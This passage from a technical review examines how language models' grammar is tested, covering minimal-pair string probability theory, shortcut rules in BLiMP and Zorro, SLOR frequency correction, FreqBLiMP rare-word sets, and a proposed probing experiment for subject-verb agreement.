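| Clause moved | 19.9, 19.3, 19.9 | 23–29% | 25–33% | 23–28% |
| All words shuffled | 11.1, 10.1, 10.5 | 39–47% | 46–53% | 46–54% |

The attention method scored between 20% and 42% across both models and all three languages. A simple baseline that joins each word to the next scored 48.9% on English newspaper text, so many of the attention method's trees are probably worse than the baseline's, and damaging the sentences can't lower the scores much further. The scores also follow sentence length more closely than the amount of damage. They are lowest for moved clauses, where the sentences are almost twice as long, and highest for full shuffles. A graded comparison should apply every type of change to the same sentences.

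The same change can also be more severe in one language than in another. Russian allows all six orders of subject, verb and object, English allows two, and Swedish requires the verb to come second. The moved clause in the English example above is stilted but arguably grammatical, while its Swedish translation breaks the verb-second rule. Taktasheva and colleagues used separate rules for each language to filter out sentences that the move had not damaged, but they report no human judgments of the remaining sentences.

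M-BART's training included restoring shuffled input, which has been suggested as the reason its trees survived damage better. This is doubtful, because the training shuffled whole sentences and not the words within them.

### Why does a shared message help?

Hu and colleagues derive the case for close pairs from their model of string probability, in which a speaker has a message and expresses it with or without an error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error and $K$ the number of different errors a speaker could make. A grammatical sentence $s$ with message $m$ then has a probability of about

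$$P(s)\approx(1-\varepsilon)\,P(m)$$

The ungrammatical partner $s'$ is one error away from $s$. It may also be one error away from other grammatical sentences, so its probability depends on the total probability $P(M_1)$ of all the messages that a single error could turn into $s'$:

$$P(s')\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(M_1)$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\log P(s)-\log P(s')\approx\log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)K}{\varepsilon}-\log\frac{P(M_1)}{P(m)}$$

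If $m$ is the only likely message behind $s'$, the last term is close to zero. The message then cancels out, and the difference reflects only how much the error lowers the sentence's probability.

The last term shows why changing a single ending isn't always enough. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". It works well when paired with the first, but compared with the second it gets extra probability from the more common message about one moon. That would explain why GPT-2 gives it a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Changing the verb instead doesn't help, since "The moons emerges" is also one error away from the common message. It is better to use nouns whose singular and plural are about equally common.

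When two sentences are unrelated, the probabilities of their messages don't cancel, so string probability can rank every matched pair correctly and still have a low AUC.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. It predicts that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, but less closely when the sentences differ more in meaning. They measured difference in meaning as the distance between the sentences in a separate embedding model, and both predictions held. This is fairly weak support, because paired sentences share most of their words, so even an n-gram model would give them related probabilities.

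A more demanding prediction is that sentence pairs with a larger gap in probability also have a larger gap in people's acceptability ratings, and this held in both languages. The relation was also predicted to weaken as the meanings in a pair diverged. It did in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in English, and its pairs varied less in how much their meanings differed.

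### But people judge single sentences

Leivada and colleagues object that people can tell "The moon emerge" is wrong without seeing the correct version. If a language model can tell only by comparing the two, it already differs from a person.

Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the system being tested. Models learn to predict text, so a test of their grammar has to compare sentences that convey the same message. Asking a model to judge whether a sentence is grammatical would also test whether it knows what "grammatical" means and can answer questions.

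The reply justifies using pairs for measurement, but it doesn't show that a model has anything like a person's judgment of a single sentence. Probes are more relevant to that because they score one sentence at a time. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested on BLiMP showed that hidden states contain information that separates grammatical from ungrammatical single sentences better than string probability does. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, so their success doesn't show that the model itself uses this information to judge sentences.

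### Close pairs with easy solutions

A pair can be as close as possible and still have a trivial solution. The rules that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote for BLiMP and Zorro include many that have nothing to do with the grammar in question:

| Set of pairs | Rule for choosing the good sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro, exchanged arguments | It begins with "the" | 100% |
| Zorro, agreement across a prepositional phrase | The second word ends in "s" exactly when the third-last word is "are", "were" or "do" | 98.4% |
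| BLiMP, "him" or "himself" | It is the shorter sentence | 100% |
| BLiMP, "ever" and similar words (two sets) | It doesn't contain "ever" | 100% |
| BLiMP, agreement with an attractor in a relative clause | An odd number of its words end in "s" | about 55% |

The first row tests one of the finer contrasts in the earlier scale, in a version where the exchange makes one sentence unacceptable, but the first word is enough to identify the acceptable sentence in every pair. The second row tests subject-verb agreement when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The rule doesn't use that noun because the subject is always the second word.

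The rule scores low in the last row, but that doesn't show that every simple rule would fail there. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that matching the verb to the leftmost noun would work for all of BLiMP's agreement sets.

They recommend the LI-Adger collection, which has more varied structures. It also has eight versions of each sentence type with different words, so researchers can measure how much a score changes when only the words do. Within a set of eight, people's ratings varied by an average of 0.288 standard deviations, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. But steady scores don't necessarily show that a model knows grammar, because a trigram model came closest to people, at 0.331.

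Hu and colleagues worry that such loosely matched pairs underestimate what models know, because one message may be more probable than the other. They themselves used a related collection that pairs a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", and discarded the quarter of pairs that differed most in spelling. Templates make close matching easy but repeat the same structure, so a test needs several templates whose correct answers differ from those any simple rule would give.

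### Frequent words and rare ones

Even a single ending changes how common the words are. As Michaelov and Arnett's counts showed, "know" is far more common than "knows", which gives the plural verb an advantage before grammar comes into it. A common correction, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, subtracts the effect of word frequency and divides by length:

$$\text{SLOR}=\frac{p-u}{\ell}$$

Here $p$ is the sentence's log probability, $u$ is the log probability it would have if each word depended only on its own frequency, and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether this is the right amount of correction. They added two adjustable numbers and fitted them to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences:

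$$\text{score}=\frac{p-\beta u+\gamma}{\ell}$$

SLOR is the special case with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$. For every Pythia and OPT model, the best $\beta$ was below 1 and the best $\gamma$ above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. The new score's correlation with people's ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. Larger models generally needed less correction for frequency, apparently because they are better at predicting rare words from context, but all of them still needed some.

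No fixed formula will therefore remove the effects of frequency and length from every model's scores. Tjuatja and colleagues note that minimal pairs let researchers control both factors when writing the sentences. For agreement, this means using each verb form equally often as the right and the wrong answer.

Researchers can also vary frequency deliberately. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets three times, once each with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words occur roughly once in every 6 million to 60 million words. One resulting pair is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

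String probability's accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare versions in seven models. This small drop also counts against the idea that the models rely on familiar word combinations. In the very rare version, 86.3% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9.3% in the original BLiMP.

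The change in accuracy again varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell by 14.1 points on the passive set that contains "lugged" and "lolled", which requires knowing that people lug things but don't loll them. It rose by 9.1 points on subject-verb agreement with an attractor inside a relative clause, perhaps because common words have more misleading associations.

But very rare words can make a test unfair. In eight sets on which the models had got worse, three English speakers could not decide on 32.5% of the very rare pairs, and chose the intended sentence in 87.7% of the rest. In three sets on which the models had held steady, the speakers chose the intended sentence about 98% of the time when they could decide. Rare words are therefore much better for testing agreement, where the information is in the word endings, than for testing rules about particular verbs.

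### A test for "this model represents the subject of the verb"

A complete test of this claim could use a linear probe that reads the subject's number just before the verb. All the test items are sentence openings, and each ends in "probably":

| | Opening | Subject of the next verb | First noun | Last noun | First noun outside a prepositional phrase | Last noun outside a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
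| A | The clerk near the farmers probably | clerk | right | wrong | right | right |
| B | Near the farmers, the clerk probably | clerk | wrong | right | right | right |
| C | Near the farmers, the clerk behind the pilots probably | clerk | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| D | The clerk that the farmers probably | farmers | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| E | The clerk that the farmers met probably | clerk | right | wrong | right | wrong |
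| F | The clerk said the farmers probably | farmers | wrong | right | wrong | right |

Each of the last four columns shows whether copying that noun's number gives the right answer when the subject differs in number from the other nouns. None of these rules passes all six constructions. D and E are especially useful because they differ only in the word "met", which changes the subject of the next verb. A longer rule could pass, as with any finite test, but it would have to depend on where clauses begin and end.

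Every construction should appear equally often with each combination of singular and plural nouns. The important combinations are those in which the subject differs in number from every other noun. Each construction has two of these, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, so the six constructions have 12 in total.

The probe reads the hidden state of "probably". This word is the same in every opening, so the probe can't get the subject's number from the word itself. If the probe read the full stop, as Wang and colleagues do, it could get the number from the verb's form. In a model that reads in both directions, the hidden state of "probably" can also carry the verb's form, so the researcher has to cut the sentence off after that word.

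**Training.** The probe learns from A and B only. This choice prevents it from succeeding merely because the hidden state stores both nouns' numbers. Let $x$ be $+1$ if the first noun is plural and $-1$ if it is singular, and let $y$ do the same for the second. Suppose the probe can compute only $ax+by$ plus a constant, which may differ between the constructions. To get both important cells right in A, where the subject is the first noun, it needs

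$$a-b+c_A>0\quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+c_A<0$$

and therefore $a>b$. In B, where the subject is the second noun, it needs

$$a-b+c_B<0\quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+c_B>0$$

and therefore $a<b$, which is a contradiction. A probe that gets all these cells right must be using something the model has already worked out about which noun matters. But with $a=2$, $b=1.5$, $c_A=0$ and $c_B=1$, the probe gets seven of the eight number combinations in A and B right. It would average 87.5% with no information about the subject, and only the score for the eighth cell would expose it.

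No noun should appear in more than one of the training, layer-selection and test sets, even if one set uses its singular and another its plural. Some test nouns should have irregular plurals, such as "women" and "children", so that a final "s" isn't a reliable cue. All the nouns should refer to people, so that they are equally plausible subjects for whatever verb follows, and their singular and plural forms should be about equally common. The test openings should also use some prepositions and past-tense verbs that don't appear in training.

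A second test set replaces the nouns with very rare ones, and a third uses invented (nonce) nouns, as in "The blicket near the daxes probably". A few speakers should choose the verb for a sample from each set, to check that the noun endings mark singular and plural clearly enough.

**Baselines.** These are the main systems to beat, all trained on the same openings as the probe:

| Baseline | What its success would mean |
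|---|---|
| Classifier given short word sequences | Local word combinations are enough |
| Linear classifier given fixed word vectors and positions | The words and their places are enough |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the model | The probe doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | There is a mistake in the procedure |

The researcher should also record which verb the model itself prefers after each opening, for example "knows" or "know".

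Accuracy is reported separately for each of the 12 cells and each set of nouns, with no overall average. Li and Kim's 5% margin over shuffled labels is suitable for detecting a signal, but the claim that the model finds the subject in every construction needs a stricter pass mark. This could be 80% in every cell, and clearly above the best baseline. The exact figure is arbitrary, so the researcher should fix it before running the test. With 300 openings in a cell, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the openings are independent, and somewhat more here because they share nouns.

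Passing the test would show that the model carries the subject's number to the verb, but the model might not carry anything else about the subject. To check, the researcher could repeat the test with another property, such as whether the subject is a person or a vehicle ("The clerk near the truck probably"). To find out whether the model uses the information, they would change the number on each noun in turn. The verb should change only when its own subject does.

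If a probe trained on constructions A and B fails on C to F, that doesn't by itself refute the claim, because the model might represent subjects differently in different constructions. The researcher should then train a new probe on all six. If the new probe succeeds, the model has the information but no single representation of it, and the claim needs narrowing. If it fails while the model still assigns higher probability to the right verbs, the information may be in another token or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

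The claim is false if the new probe and the model's own verb choices both fail in the same cells. For instance, both might be right about 95% of the time in A, B, C, D and F but only 5% in E. The model would then prefer "know" after "The clerk that the farmers met probably". Its scores would match the last column of the table, so it would be following the last noun outside a prepositional phrase, whether or not that noun is the subject.
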